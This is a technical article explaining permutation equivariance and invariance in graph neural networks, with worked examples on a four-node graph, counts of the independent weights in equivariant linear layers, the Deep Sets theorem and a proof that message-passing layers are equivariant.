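# Permutation equivariance in neural networks: why graph networks respect node reordering and fully connected networks must learn it

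## Graphs, node labels and what equivariance means

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each of which joins two nodes. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. In a social network, the nodes are people and the edges are friendships. A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph as input and computes something about its nodes, pairs of nodes, or the whole graph. GNNs are now standard tools. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das and colleagues, 2026) sorts more than 200 published designs, with uses ranging from predicting the properties of molecules to recommendation.

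Designers build permutation equivariance into graph networks. Renumbering the input nodes renumbers the node outputs in the same way and changes nothing else about them. The design of a fully connected network, the plainest type of neural network, doesn't guarantee this property, but the network can get close to it by training on examples.

Equivariance matters because a graph's nodes have no inherent order, but a computer has to store them in one. Veličković (2023) notes in *Everything is Connected*, a short survey of the field, that the usual way of representing a graph as matrices imposes an arbitrary order on its nodes. Bahi (2026) writes in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* that a function that treats this order as real is "modelling an artefact of how the data happened to be stored".

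### One graph, many matrices

Take a graph with four nodes, labelled 1 to 4, and the edges 1-2, 1-3, 2-3 and 3-4. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, and node 4 is connected only to node 3. Each node also has a feature, which is some data about that node. For an atom, this might be a list with its element and charge. Here it is a single number that matches the node's label at the start, which makes the nodes easy to track later. A label is only a node's place in the list, and a node keeps its feature when its label changes.

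Two matrices represent a graph and its node features. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 in row i and column j if an edge joins nodes i and j, and a 0 otherwise. The feature matrix X has one row per node.

```
A                 X
0 1 1 0           1
1 0 1 0           2
1 1 0 1           3
0 0 1 0           4
```

With n nodes and F numbers per node, A is n × n and X is n × F. A is symmetric, because an edge from 1 to 3 is also an edge from 3 to 1.

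Node relabelling means renumbering the nodes while leaving the edges between them alone. A permutation matrix P does the bookkeeping. It is an n × n table of 0s and 1s with exactly one 1 in each row and each column, and a 1 in row i, column j means that old node j becomes new node i. Suppose node 4 moves to the front of the list and the other three each shift back one place. Then:

```
P                 PAPᵀ              PX
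0 0 0 1           0 0 0 1           4
1 0 0 0           0 0 1 1           1
0 1 0 0           0 1 0 1           2
0 0 1 0           1 1 1 0           3
```

Multiplying X by P on the left reorders its rows, so X becomes PX. Nodes index both the rows and the columns of the adjacency matrix A, so both must be reordered. Multiplying by P on the left reorders the rows, and multiplying by the transpose Pᵀ on the right reorders the columns to match, so A becomes PAPᵀ. The new entry for nodes i and k is the sum of P_ij A_jl P_kl over all j and l. The product P_ij P_kl is 1 when j is the old number of i and l is the old number of k, and 0 otherwise, so the new entry equals the old entry for the same two nodes. The triangle now consists of nodes 2, 3 and 4, and the tail is node 1, which still has the feature 4.

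P has to reorder both tables, A and X. The book chapter *Graphs* describes them as "synchronised" because row u of each refers to the same node. Reordering only X would assign the feature 4 to a corner of the triangle, which would produce a different graph.

Two graphs that differ only in the order of their nodes are called isomorphic. This is the standard term, and *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021), a long treatment of symmetry in neural networks by Michael Bronstein, Joan Bruna, Taco Cohen and Petar Veličković, also uses it. The orbit of an input is the set of all inputs that relabelling can produce from it. Sverdlov (2026), in *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks*, describes the members of an orbit as different representations of one underlying object. For example, the same molecule can be stored in many files that list its atoms in different orders.

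Four nodes can be ordered in 4! = 24 ways, but if we ignore the features, some of those orderings produce the same matrix. Swapping nodes 1 and 2 leaves A unchanged, because both sit in the triangle and have the same neighbours apart from each other. A relabelling that leaves A unchanged is called an automorphism. This graph has only two, the swap and the trivial one that does nothing, because node 4 is the only node with one edge and node 3 is the only node with three, so neither can trade places with another node. Each distinct matrix therefore comes from exactly two of the 24 orderings, and 24/2 = 12 different matrices describe the same graph. Counting directly gives the same number, since the matrix is determined by the label of the tail (four choices) and the label of the node it hangs from (three choices).

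When the features are restored, the swap is no longer an automorphism, because it turns the feature list (1, 2, 3, 4) into (2, 1, 3, 4). All 24 orderings now give different inputs. In *Approximately Equivariant Graph Networks*, Huang, Levie and Villar (2023) also include node weights in their definition of automorphisms, and they observe that real-world graphs tend to be asymmetric. There are exceptions, such as the Folkman graph, which has 3,840 automorphisms (*Geometric Deep Learning*). But graphs usually have few symmetries, so the size of their orbit is at or near n!, the total number of orderings.

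The orbit of the input, which is the collection of 12 matrices, is different from the orbit of a node. Graph theorists and some papers on GNNs, including *Edge-Level Automorphism in GNNs* (2026), use the second term for the set of nodes that automorphisms can map that node to. Without features, the triangle with a tail has three such sets: nodes 1 and 2 together, node 3 alone, and node 4 alone.

### The two definitions

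Let f be a function that takes a graph and returns one row of numbers per node. It is permutation equivariant if

f(PAPᵀ, PX) = P f(A, X) for every permutation matrix P.

Relabelling first and then computing gives the same result as computing first and then relabelling. Now let f return a single output for the whole graph. It is permutation invariant if

f(PAPᵀ, PX) = f(A, X) for every permutation matrix P.

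A good test case is the function that replaces each node's feature with the sum of its neighbours' features, written AX in matrix form. On the graph as first stored, it returns (5, 4, 7, 3). The first entry is 5 because node 1 has neighbours 2 and 3, whose features add up to 5. On the relabelled graph, it returns (3, 5, 4, 7), which is the same list with its last entry moved to the front, just as P moved the nodes. The outputs move with the nodes for any relabelling P. Relabelling turns AX into (PAPᵀ)(PX), and since Pᵀ undoes P, PᵀP is the identity matrix and the product simplifies to P(AX).

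A running total, which gives each node the sum of its own feature and all the features above it in the list, is not equivariant. It returns (1, 3, 6, 10) for the original order and (4, 5, 7, 10) for the new one, whereas an equivariant function would have returned (10, 1, 3, 6) for the new order. The running total fails because "above it in the list" has no meaning in the graph. Its last entry is invariant, however, because it is the sum of all the features, which is 10 in any order. The number of edges is also invariant, but "the feature of node 1" is not, since it changes from 1 to 4.

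Both definitions require the condition to hold for every P. One successful check proves very little, because a function such as "the feature of node 1" is unchanged by any relabelling that keeps node 1 in first place. But testing all n! orderings is unnecessary. If a function passes for P and for Q on every input, it also passes for the relabelling that applies one after the other, and any ordering can be built from swaps of two adjacent labels. Checking the n − 1 adjacent swaps is therefore enough, provided each check holds for all inputs.

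Invariance and equivariance don't guarantee that a function is useful. A function that returns zero for every graph is invariant. The edge count is also invariant and more informative, but it can't separate the triangle with a tail from a square, because both have four nodes and four edges. As Sverdlov explains, symmetry determines which inputs a function must treat alike, but not whether it can tell the remaining inputs apart.

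### Which tasks call for which property

The choice between the two depends on what the network has to predict.

Some tasks need one output per node, such as predicting which atom in a molecule will react or what each protein in a network of interacting proteins does. These tasks call for equivariance. An invariant network would return the same list of scores in the same order even after the atoms were reordered, and so would assign scores to the wrong atoms.

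Other tasks need a single output for the whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic. This output should be invariant to node order. Bahi's example is solubility, which does not depend on the order in which the atoms are listed.

A third group of tasks scores pairs of nodes: whether two people will become friends, say, or whether two drugs cause side effects when a patient takes both. The output is now an n × n table S with one score per pair, and it has to transform the way the adjacency matrix does, with rows and columns moving together:

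S(PAPᵀ, PX) = P S(A, X) Pᵀ.

This is still equivariance, but for an output with two node indices instead of one. It follows easily once the node outputs are equivariant. One common recipe, which Bahi gives, scores a pair of nodes by the dot product of their output vectors, then squashes the result into a probability. If H holds those vectors as rows, the table of dot products is HHᵀ, and relabelling turns it into (PH)(PH)ᵀ = P(HHᵀ)Pᵀ. Squashing each entry separately preserves this equivariance. In the running example, with neighbour sums as the node outputs, the pair 3-4 has the score 7 × 3 = 21. After relabelling, the same two nodes are numbered 4 and 1, and their score is still 21.

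Veličković describes another method, which concatenates the two vectors and feeds them to a trained classifier. This method is also equivariant because the same classifier scores every pair. However, it can score (u, v) differently from (v, u). Equivariance under relabelling allows this, so anyone who wants symmetric scores has to enforce the symmetry separately.

### Why a chain of equivariant steps is equivariant

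Real networks stack many layers, and nobody wants to prove equivariance afresh for each stack. Fortunately the property survives stacking. Say that each layer takes the adjacency matrix and the current node states and returns new node states:

H₁ = f₁(A, X), then H₂ = f₂(A, H₁), and so on.

When the network receives the relabelled graph, the first layer returns PH₁ if it is equivariant. The second layer then receives PAPᵀ and PH₁, a relabelled version of its earlier input, and returns PH₂ if it is also equivariant. The same reasoning applies to each later equivariant layer. Applying the same nonlinear function to each number separately is also equivariant, because the result is the same whether the rows are reordered before or after. One such function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative numbers to zero.

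To give a single answer about the whole graph, the network ends with a readout, which combines all the node states into one output, most simply by adding them up. If the readout r is invariant, then r(PAPᵀ, PH) = r(A, H), and the entire network is invariant. In *Quantum Graph Neural Networks*, Sharifi and Shirazi (2026) call equivariant layers followed by an invariant readout the standard blueprint. The proof doesn't depend on what happens inside a layer, so they can apply the same definition to layers that run as quantum circuits.

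The proof uses the equivariance of every layer. If a layer in the middle computes a running total over the nodes, which depends on their order, the network is no longer guaranteed to be equivariant, though later layers may happen to remove that dependence.

### Fully connected networks and inductive bias

A fully connected network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), is a stack of layers in which every unit has its own weight for every input. Each unit adds a constant to the weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a nonlinear function. In *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) describe such a layer as one in which all inputs can affect all outputs and no weight is reused.

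The four-node graph is typically given to such a network as a list of 20 numbers, the 16 entries of A followed by the 4 entries of X. A unit in the first layer then has 20 weights, one for each position in the list. Relabelling the nodes rearranges the numbers in the list but not the weights. Position 17, for instance, holds the first node's feature, which is 1 under the original numbering and 4 under the new one.

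The two kinds of network differ in inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some solutions to others before it sees any data. The term goes back to Tom Mitchell's 1980 work. Battaglia and colleagues list several sources of this preference, including a penalty on large weights and, as here, the network's architecture. They rate the relational bias of a fully connected layer as weak, whereas a graph network is built to treat node order as irrelevant.

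A network needs a preference between rules because more than one rule can fit the training data. Suppose that the best-connected node is third in every training graph, as it is in the running example. Then "the number of edges at node 3" and "the largest number of edges at any node" fit the data equally well. Both equal 3 in the example as first stored, but relabeling it lowers the count at node 3 to 2 and leaves the largest count at 3. An invariant network can't represent the rule about node 3, so it can't learn that rule. A fully connected network can represent both, and which one it learns depends on the details of its training.

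Inductive biases often limit the functions a learner can express, but in return the learner needs fewer training examples to reach a given accuracy. Battaglia and colleagues warn that a bias that does not match the problem hurts performance because its constraints are too strong.

### A symmetry that needs no experiment

That cannot happen with node order for most graphs, because relabelling the nodes is a passive symmetry. Villar, Hogg and colleagues (2023), in *Towards fully covariant machine learning*, take the distinction between active and passive symmetries from physics. An active symmetry is a regularity that people discover by observation. For example, the fundamental laws of physics appear to be the same in one place as in another, but an experiment could in principle refute this. A passive symmetry comes from a free choice in how the data are written down, such as whether lengths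 are in metres or feet, or where the x-axis points. Nothing in the world depends on such choices, so the symmetry is exact by definition and can be established without data. Villar and colleagues name the relabelling of graph nodes as the most visible passive symmetry in machine learning.

A protein probably folds the same way regardless of its orientation in the test tube. This is an active symmetry, based on the observation that gravity has no noticeable effect on folding. Protein folding also has passive symmetries, because the fold doesn't depend on which coordinate axes a chemist uses to record the atoms or which atom comes first in the file.

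Physicists who work with discrete models of space have reached the same view of node labels. In *Observables are glocal*, Broukal, Di Biagio and colleagues (2025) argue that node labels play the same role in a graph as coordinates do in a continuous space. They dispute the title of Tullio Regge's well-known paper on discrete gravity, "General relativity without coordinates". Regge used no continuous coordinates, but anyone who writes down a graph must first number its points, and the physics cannot depend on whether a point is numbered 6 or 42.

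There is a catch. A passive symmetry is exact only when everything that depends on the choice changes together. Villar and colleagues illustrate this with a double pendulum on springs. Its motion comes out the same under any rotation of the axes, so long as the direction of gravity rotates along with the positions and velocities. Leave gravity out of the inputs, and only the rotations and reflections that keep the vertical direction fixed still work. (In their experiment a symmetric model that had to work out the missing vector for itself recovered the direction of gravity to within 0.00016 radians.)

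The adjacency matrix A plays the same role as gravity in that example. If A is one of the inputs, all 24 relabellings of the four-node graph are symmetries. If A is fixed and only the features are permuted, the only relabellings that are still symmetries by default are the graph's automorphisms, the 2 that leave A unchanged. Huang and colleagues study this second case, where many sets of features share one fixed graph, and they class its symmetries as active. Their example is a human skeleton with joints as nodes. Swapping the data of the left and right joints turns a left-handed person into a right-handed one. This describes a different person rather than relabelling the same one, so whether a prediction should carry over depends on facts about people.

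This question doesn't arise for ordinary relabelling unless the numbering itself carries information, as when node 1 is the same user in every snapshot of a social network. Villar and colleagues go further and write that methods without the constraint are "doomed to make certain kinds of mistakes". This is fair as a claim about guarantees but closer to a conjecture as a claim about accuracy. They themselves call the expected gains a conjecture and support it with toy examples. The definition of a graph is enough to show that the correct answer respects relabelling, but not how many examples a fully connected network needs before its answers do too, or how far off they remain.

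## Which linear layers commute with every relabelling

A designer can use equivariance to test a given function, or treat it as an equation and solve for the functions that satisfy it. Each layer of an ordinary network starts with a linear map, which multiplies the input by a table of weights. If that map must commute with every relabelling, most of the weights can no longer be chosen independently, and we can count exactly how many still can.

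### One number per node

Leave the edges out at first. Each of n nodes carries one number, and these numbers form a column x. A layer multiplies x by an n × n weight matrix W, where W_ij is the weight that node j's value gets in node i's output. The layer is equivariant if W(Px) = P(Wx) for every x and every P, or in other words if

WP = PW for every permutation matrix P.

Multiplying both sides on the right by Pᵀ gives W = PWPᵀ. The right-hand side is the formula for relabelling an adjacency matrix, so every relabelling must leave W unchanged.

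For any two nodes i and k, some relabelling turns i into k. W has to stay the same, so W_kk = W_ii, and all the diagonal weights are equal. Similarly, for any two different nodes i and j and any two different nodes k and l, a single relabelling can turn i into k and j into l, so W_kl = W_ij, and all the off-diagonal weights are equal. These are the only constraints, because relabelling never merges two nodes into one and so can't move an off-diagonal entry onto the diagonal. The diagonal value can therefore differ from the off-diagonal value.

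Write b for the off-diagonal weight and a + b for the diagonal one. Then

W = aI + b11ᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of n ones, which makes 11ᵀ a table full of ones. Every matrix of this form does commute with P, because reordering the rows or columns of a table of ones changes nothing. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, state the result for a layer that also applies a nonlinear function to each output.

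Each node's output is *a* times its own value plus *b* times the sum of all the values. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the features (1, 2, 3, 4) of the triangle with a tail add up to 10, and the layer returns (12, 14, 16, 18). For the relabelled list (4, 1, 2, 3) it returns (18, 12, 14, 16), which is the original output relabelled in the same way.

A linear layer that commutes with every relabelling of n nodes has 2 free weights, while an unconstrained layer has n². For ten nodes, that is 2 weights instead of 100. A fully connected layer can also commute with every relabelling, but only if its 100 weights happen to satisfy 98 equations.

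In practice, layers take several numbers per node and add a constant, called a bias. The lecture notes *Permutation Invariant and Equivariant Linear Layers* give the general form, in which a and b become two small matrices that mix a node's features and are the same for every node. Every node also gets the same bias. With ten nodes, 16 features in and 16 out, the equivariant layer has 2 × 16 × 16 + 16 = 528 parameters, compared with 25,760 for a fully connected layer.

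If a layer had to commute with fewer relabellings, fewer of its weights would be tied. For example, if it only had to handle the triangle with a tail, always stored in the same order, W would only have to commute with that graph's two automorphisms, and 10 of its 16 weights would be independent.

### Layers that act on the adjacency matrix

The layer aI + b11ᵀ does not use the edges, so it suits a set, which is a graph without edges. To use the edges, a linear layer must take the whole adjacency matrix as input. Maron, Ben-Hamu and colleagues (2018) found all the equivariant linear layers of this kind in *Invariant and Equivariant Graph Networks*.

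In a layer that turns one n × n table into another, each weight has four indices, two for the output entry (i, j) and two for the input entry (k, l). Relabelling applies the same permutation to all four. As before, the layer is equivariant exactly when two weights are equal whenever some relabelling turns the indices of one into those of the other.

Such a relabelling exists exactly when both weights have repeated indices in the same positions. The weight from input entry (1, 2) to output entry (1, 3) has the indices 1, 3, 1, 2, with the output indices listed first, and only the first and third are equal. The weight from (2, 4) to (2, 1) has the indices 2, 1, 2, 4, which follow the same pattern, so the two weights must be equal. The weight from (1, 2) to (3, 4) has four different indices, and no relabelling can make two of them equal, so it can take a different value.

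The number of independent weights is therefore the number of ways in which four indices can coincide:

- All four agree: 1 way.
- Three agree and one differs: 4 ways.
- They form two separate pairs: 3 ways.
- One pair agrees and the other two indices stand alone: 6 ways.
- All four differ: 1 way.

The total is 15, the fourth Bell number. The k-th Bell number counts the ways to sort k objects into groups, and the sequence begins 1, 2, 5, 15. The same argument covers other kinds of input and output, because each weight has as many indices as its input and output combined.

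| Layer | Indices per weight | Independent weights if equivariant | Weights if unconstrained, ten nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node values to one number | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Node values to node values | 2 | 2 | 100 |
| Matrix to one number | 2 | 2 | 100 |
| Matrix to node values | 3 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Matrix to matrix | 4 | 15 | 10,000 |

An equivariant linear layer that maps matrices to matrices has 15 independent weights. A layer that maps a matrix to one row per node has 5, plus 2 more if it also receives one feature per node. The book chapter *Graphs* mistakenly gives 15 for this second case. Relabelling must also leave the bias unchanged, so a matrix-to-matrix layer has 2 bias parameters, one for the diagonal and one for all other entries.

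Maron and colleagues also give an easily programmed operation for each of the 15 weights. One copies the matrix unchanged, one transposes it by swapping rows and columns, and one keeps the diagonal and sets the rest to zero. Three write the row sums along the rows, down the columns or onto the diagonal, and three more do the same with the column sums. Two write the total of all entries either everywhere or only on the diagonal, and two do the same with the total of the diagonal entries. The last two write the diagonal entries along the rows or down the columns. Any equivariant linear layer from matrix to matrix is a weighted sum of these operations.

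In the triangle with a tail, the row sums of A are (2, 2, 3, 1), the number of edges at each node. The sum of all entries is 8, twice the number of edges, because A records each edge once in each direction. A has a zero diagonal and equals its transpose, so several of the operations coincide or vanish. Maron and colleagues count 11 distinct operations for a symmetric table and only 6 if its diagonal is also zero, as it is for an ordinary adjacency matrix. This reduction applies only to the first layer, because its output tables need not be symmetric or have a zero diagonal.

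In *The general theory of permutation equivarant neural networks*, Thiede, Hy and Kondor (2020) derived the same 15-term formula by a different method, Fourier analysis on the group of permutations. They also found that 7 terms remain if both the input and the output have zeros on the diagonal. Counting patterns also gives 7 when i and j must differ and k and l must differ.

A layer can tie too many weights. In 2018, Jason Hartford and colleagues published a layer for tables whose rows and columns stand for different things, such as users and films, and can therefore be reordered independently. This group of symmetries is larger than the one that applies the same reordering to both, and it leaves 4 independent weights, which multiply the entry itself, its row sum, its column sum and the total. But such a layer can't single out the diagonal or the transpose, because separate reorderings of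 rows and columns preserve neither.

Maron and colleagues tested how much this matters by training networks with either the 4 operations or the 15 on 10,000 random 40 × 40 tables with entries between 0 and 10. One task was to average each table with its transpose. The 15-operation network reached a mean squared error of about 0.00001, against 2.09 for the 4-operation network and 4.17 for always predicting the mean. More training would not have helped the 4-operation network, because it can use entry (i, j) but can't pick out entry (j, i). Its best prediction is therefore half of entry (i, j) plus half the average entry, which gives a theoretical error of about 2.08.

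### Why the count does not depend on n

A pattern records only which indices are equal, so it does not depend on the number of nodes. Adding an eleventh node to a graph of ten creates 4,641 new weights in a matrix-to-matrix layer, and each belongs to one of the 15 existing groups. *Universal Invariant and Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* (2019) says that the 15 coefficients define the "same" operator for every n.

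Graphs with fewer than four nodes are an exception because, as the lecture notes point out, four different indices need at least four nodes. The triangle with a tail is just large enough. With three nodes, the all-different pattern can't occur, and 14 weights remain. Maron and colleagues also show that the number of independent weights is the mean of f^k over all relabellings, where f is the number of nodes that keep their label and k is the number of indices. Three nodes have six relabellings. One keeps all three labels, three keep one label, and two keep none, so with four indices the formula also gives (81 + 3)/6 = 14.

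A network made of such layers can run on graphs of any size without new weights, which a fully connected network can't do, but it may be less accurate at sizes it wasn't trained on. When Maron and colleagues applied networks trained on 40 × 40 tables to tables of size 30 and 50, the error on the transpose task rose to 0.0053 and 0.0013, still far below 4.17. On another task, summing the diagonal, the network did not transfer well. Weights that work at every size do exist for this task, because the diagonal sum is one of the two equivariant maps from a matrix to a number, but training at a single size found weights that fit only that size. The researchers suggest training on several sizes.

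For a fixed n, sums and averages are interchangeable, since b can include the factor 1/n. The choice matters when the same layer is applied to graphs of different sizes, because only the sum grows with the number of nodes.

### Adding the nonlinearity

Stacking linear layers produces another linear layer, so networks put a nonlinear function such as ReLU between them. Applying the same function to each entry separately preserves equivariance, because a permutation only moves the entries around.

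Other symmetries limit the choice of nonlinear functions more than permutations do, as Blum-Smith and Villar (2022) note for general groups in *Machine learning and invariant theory*. For example, rotating the vector (1, 0) by 180 degrees gives (−1, 0), and applying ReLU then gives (0, 0). Applying ReLU first leaves (1, 0) unchanged, and rotating it then gives (−1, 0), so ReLU does not commute with this rotation.

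A layer can also combine nodes with a nonlinear operation if the result does not depend on their order. Zaheer and colleagues replace the sum in aI + b11ᵀ with the maximum over the set and report that this works better in some applications.

### Sums are enough for sets

The results so far describe single linear layers. Zaheer and colleagues also asked what an entire invariant function of a set can look like, with no restriction to linear steps. Their answer, known as Deep Sets, is that every such function has the form

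f(X) = ρ(Σ φ(x)),

where the sum runs over the elements x of the set X. The function φ turns each element into a number or a list of numbers, addition combines them, and ρ turns the total into the answer. In a network, φ and ρ are ordinary trained networks, and φ is the same for every element.

One half of the theorem is immediate because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The other half has a short proof when there are finitely many possible elements, say m. Let φ map the j-th possible element to a list of m numbers, with a 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. The sum is then a tally of how often each element occurs. Two collections with the same tally differ at most in their order, so an invariant f has the same value on both. Let ρ map each tally to that value, so that f equals ρ applied to the sum.

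Chemists routinely use this construction in molecular formulas. If the possible elements are carbon, hydrogen and oxygen, the tally for ethanol is (2, 6, 1), written C₂H₆O. Dimethyl ether has the same formula but different bonds, so no function of the set of atoms can tell the two molecules apart. A graph network may be able to, because its input includes the bonds.

Zaheer and colleagues proved more than the finite case. They allow an infinite list of possible elements, number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let φ turn element number c into 4^(−c). A single number then encodes the whole set. But Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets*, observe that this encoding breaks down when elements repeat. Four copies of element 2 add up to 4/16 = 1/4, the same as one copy of element 1. (If collections have at most N elements, a base of N + 1 in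 place of 4 repairs this, since each digit can then hold a full count.)

### How wide the sum has to be

Encoding a set in one number relies on its elements coming from a list of separate possibilities. Measurements such as charges or distances are real numbers, and neural networks compute continuous functions of them, meaning that a small change in the input makes a small change in the output. Encoding a set of such measurements therefore generally takes more than one number.

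For sets of exactly M numbers between 0 and 1, Zaheer and colleagues let φ(x) be the list of powers 1, x, x², up to x^M. Summing each power over the set gives M + 1 sums, which determine the set. For example, if two numbers add up to 5 and their squares add up to 17, their product must be (25 − 17)/2 = 4, so they are the roots of t² − 5t + 4, which are 1 and 4. The same method works for larger sets, with polynomials of higher degree. Because the roots of a polynomial vary continuously with its coefficients, ρ can be continuous too. The first sum is always M, so only the other M depend on the numbers in the set.

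Zaheer and colleagues conjectured that the form ρ(Σφ(x)) holds exactly for sets of real numbers with no fixed size. Wagstaff and colleagues disproved this for continuous functions. For sets of up to M real numbers, a sum Σφ(x) with M components is enough to represent every continuous invariant function, and a sum with fewer is not.

Even computing the maximum requires the full width. If ρ can compute the largest element from the sum for sets of every size up to M, then subtracting φ of that element leaves the sum for the other elements, from which ρ can compute the next largest. Repeating this recovers the whole set. The sum would therefore encode M independent real numbers continuously and without collisions, which a theorem of topology shows is impossible in fewer than M dimensions.

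A maximum is easier to approximate than to represent exactly. Let φ(x) = e^(tx) and ρ(s) = ln(s)/t. For a set of M numbers, applying ρ to the sum of the φ(x) values gives a result that exceeds the true maximum by at most ln(M)/t, so a single summed number can get arbitrarily close if t is large enough. But Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets*, prove that the sum still needs M dimensions to approximate all continuous invariant functions. With one dimension fewer, the worst-case error on some functions made of flat pieces is no better than that of a model that always outputs 0. This bound concerns the hardest functions and the worst inputs, so it doesn't imply that a typical task needs M dimensions.

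Elements with D features each, such as atoms with a charge and a position, require a greater width. *Polynomial Width is Sufficient for Set Representation with High-dimensional Features* (2023) shows that the width need only grow polynomially with D and the number of elements, N. *Universal Representation of Permutation-Invariant Functions on Vectors and Tensors* (2023) lowers this to the order of N × D, provided that a continuous function can assign each element an identifying number.

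### From perceptrons to graph layers

Tying weights to match a symmetry is an idea about half a century older than most graph networks. Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, studied the perceptron, a device that answers a yes-or-no question by checking whether a weighted sum exceeds a threshold. They proved in their group invariance theorem that if the answer stays the same under some group of permutations of the input, a perceptron can always use equal weights for all the terms that the group can exchange.

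The proof averages two weighted sums. Suppose that αx₁ + βx₂ exceeds the threshold exactly when the answer is yes, and that swapping x₁ and x₂ never changes the answer. When the answer is yes, αx₂ + βx₁ also exceeds the threshold, and so does the average of the two sums, which gives x₁ and x₂ the same weight, (α + β)/2. When the answer is no, neither sum exceeds the threshold, so their average doesn't either.

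The theorem is weaker than the result for W because it shows only that the weights can be equal, not that they must be. For example, a perceptron can check whether two inputs of 0 or 1 are both 1 by testing 2x₁ + 3x₂ > 4, even though the weights differ. Its output depends only on whether the sum exceeds the threshold, so many choices of weights give the same answers. If a layer outputs the sum itself, changing any weight changes the output for some inputs.

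Minsky and Papert (1969) wanted the theorem mainly to show what perceptrons can't do. If the group can move any input point to any other, a perceptron that looks at single points can only compare the number of active points with a threshold. So a single perceptron that reads the entries of A and gives the same answer for every relabelling can only compare the graph's number of edges with a threshold. It can't separate the triangle with a tail from a square, because both have four edges. In *Perceptrons*, they also wrote that "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure".

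*Building symmetries into feedforward networks* (Shawe-Taylor, 1989) extended the theorem to networks with several layers. If the permutations of the inputs extend to permutations of all the units, and the weights are unchanged by them, the output must be invariant. In the paper's example, a network of this kind learned to recognise graphs regardless of their numbering, and it compared favourably with earlier attempts that used standard training. *Symmetries and Discriminability in Feedforward Network Architectures* (Shawe-Taylor, 1993) examined which graphs such "symmetry networks" can tell apart.

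This work was then overlooked for long enough that others repeated it. According to *Probabilistic symmetries and invariant neural networks* (2019), Siamak Ravanbakhsh, Jeff Schneider and Barnabás Póczos rediscovered its main findings in 2017, including the rule that connections must share a weight if the symmetry can exchange them, and added new designs and applications. Ravanbakhsh and Póczos also co-wrote *Deep Sets* that year. Ravanbakhsh was a co-author again in 2018 on the paper that introduced Hartford's layer for pairs of sets, and Maron and colleagues published their 15 operations at the end of that year.

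Those 15 operations give the most general linear layer on a graph's matrix that commutes with every relabelling, but networks built from them did not outperform earlier methods. On eight standard datasets, Maron and colleagues matched the best methods of the time on the three from social networks and did slightly worse on the five from biology. They also prove that their networks can approximate any message-passing network, in which nodes exchange information only with their neighbours. The generality requires a lot of memory, because every layer stores a full n × n table for each feature, which comes to a trillion numbers per feature for a social network of a million people.

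## How message passing keeps node labels out of the calculation

In each layer of a message-passing network, every node combines its own state with a summary of its neighbours' states. The network stores one state per node, so it needs far less memory than the most general equivariant layers, which store one entry per pair of nodes.

### Messages, updates and a readout

As Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017) showed in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, at least eight published graph networks follow the same scheme. Each node v has a state h_v, which starts as its features. N(v) is the set of v's neighbours, and e_vw holds any data about the edge between v and w, such as the type of a chemical bond. One layer, or round, has two steps:

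m_v = Σ M(h_v, h_w, e_vw), where the sum runs over all w in N(v)

new h_v = U(h_v, m_v).

The message function M computes one message per neighbour, the sum aggregates the messages, and the update function U combines the total with the node's old state. After the last round, a readout function R turns all the states into one answer:

ŷ = R({h_v : v is a node of the graph}).

The network learns M, U and R from data. M and U can differ between rounds, but all nodes use the same M and U within a round. Gilmer and colleagues require R to give the same output for any order of the states, because otherwise the answer would depend on how the nodes are numbered. Their best network predicted all 13 properties in a dataset of about 130,000 small organic molecules more accurately than earlier methods, and for 11 of them its error was within the target that chemists use.

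Scarselli, Gori and colleagues used this idea in 2009, before it was called message passing. In *The Graph Neural Network Model*, they also computed each node's state as a sum of contributions from its neighbours, but they repeated the update until the states stopped changing rather than for a fixed number of rounds.

The triangle with a tail shows one round at work. Let each message be the neighbour's feature, and let the update double the node's own feature and add the messages:

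h(v) = 2x(v) + the sum of x(w) over the neighbours w of v.

The readout adds up the results. Now swap labels 1 and 4, so that the tail comes first in the list and a corner of the triangle comes last, and run the same calculation again:

```
Original labels               Labels 1 and 4 swapped
1:  2×1 + (2 + 3)     =  7    1:  2×4 + (3)         = 11
2:  2×2 + (1 + 3)     =  8    2:  2×2 + (3 + 1)     =  8
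3:  2×3 + (1 + 2 + 4) = 13    3:  2×3 + (4 + 2 + 1) = 13
4:  2×4 + (3)         = 11    4:  2×1 + (2 + 3)     =  7
Sum                     39    Sum                     39
```

The outputs change from (7, 8, 13, 11) to (11, 8, 13, 7), which is the same swap as in the labels, and their sum stays at 39. In the calculations for nodes 2 and 3, only the order of the terms in brackets changes.

### The proof

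Let π(v) be the new label of node v, and mark quantities on the relabelled graph with a prime. Then h′_π(v) = h_v after every round, for any graph, any relabelling and any choice of M and U. This means each node has the same state under its new label as under its old one.

1. Relabelling moves the features along with the nodes, so the claim holds before the first round. Suppose that it holds before some later round.
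2. Relabelling keeps the edges, so π(w) is a neighbour of π(v) exactly when w is a neighbour of v. The edge between them also keeps its data.
3. For each such pair, M therefore has the same three inputs as before, and it returns the same message.
4. Node π(v) thus receives the same collection of messages that v received, possibly in a different order. A sum ignores the order, and so does a mean or a maximum.
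5. U has the same two inputs as before, so it returns the same new state. The claim holds after this round too, and by induction it holds after every round.

This is permutation equivariance, and with a readout that ignores order, the answer for the whole graph is invariant.

Jain, Veličković and Liò (2023) give this argument in full in an appendix to *Neural Priority Queues for Graph Neural Networks (GNNs)*, and *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* (2026) has a short version for messages that multiply edge features by node states. A similar argument applies to Scarselli's network, which is designed so that its states have exactly one equilibrium. Relabelling that equilibrium gives an equilibrium of the relabelled graph, which also has only one, so the network must reach it.

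### The two conditions

The proof requires the layer to apply the same function at every node and to use an aggregator that does not depend on the order of its inputs. According to Bahi, these two properties distinguish a graph network from a fully connected network that receives all the features in one long list.

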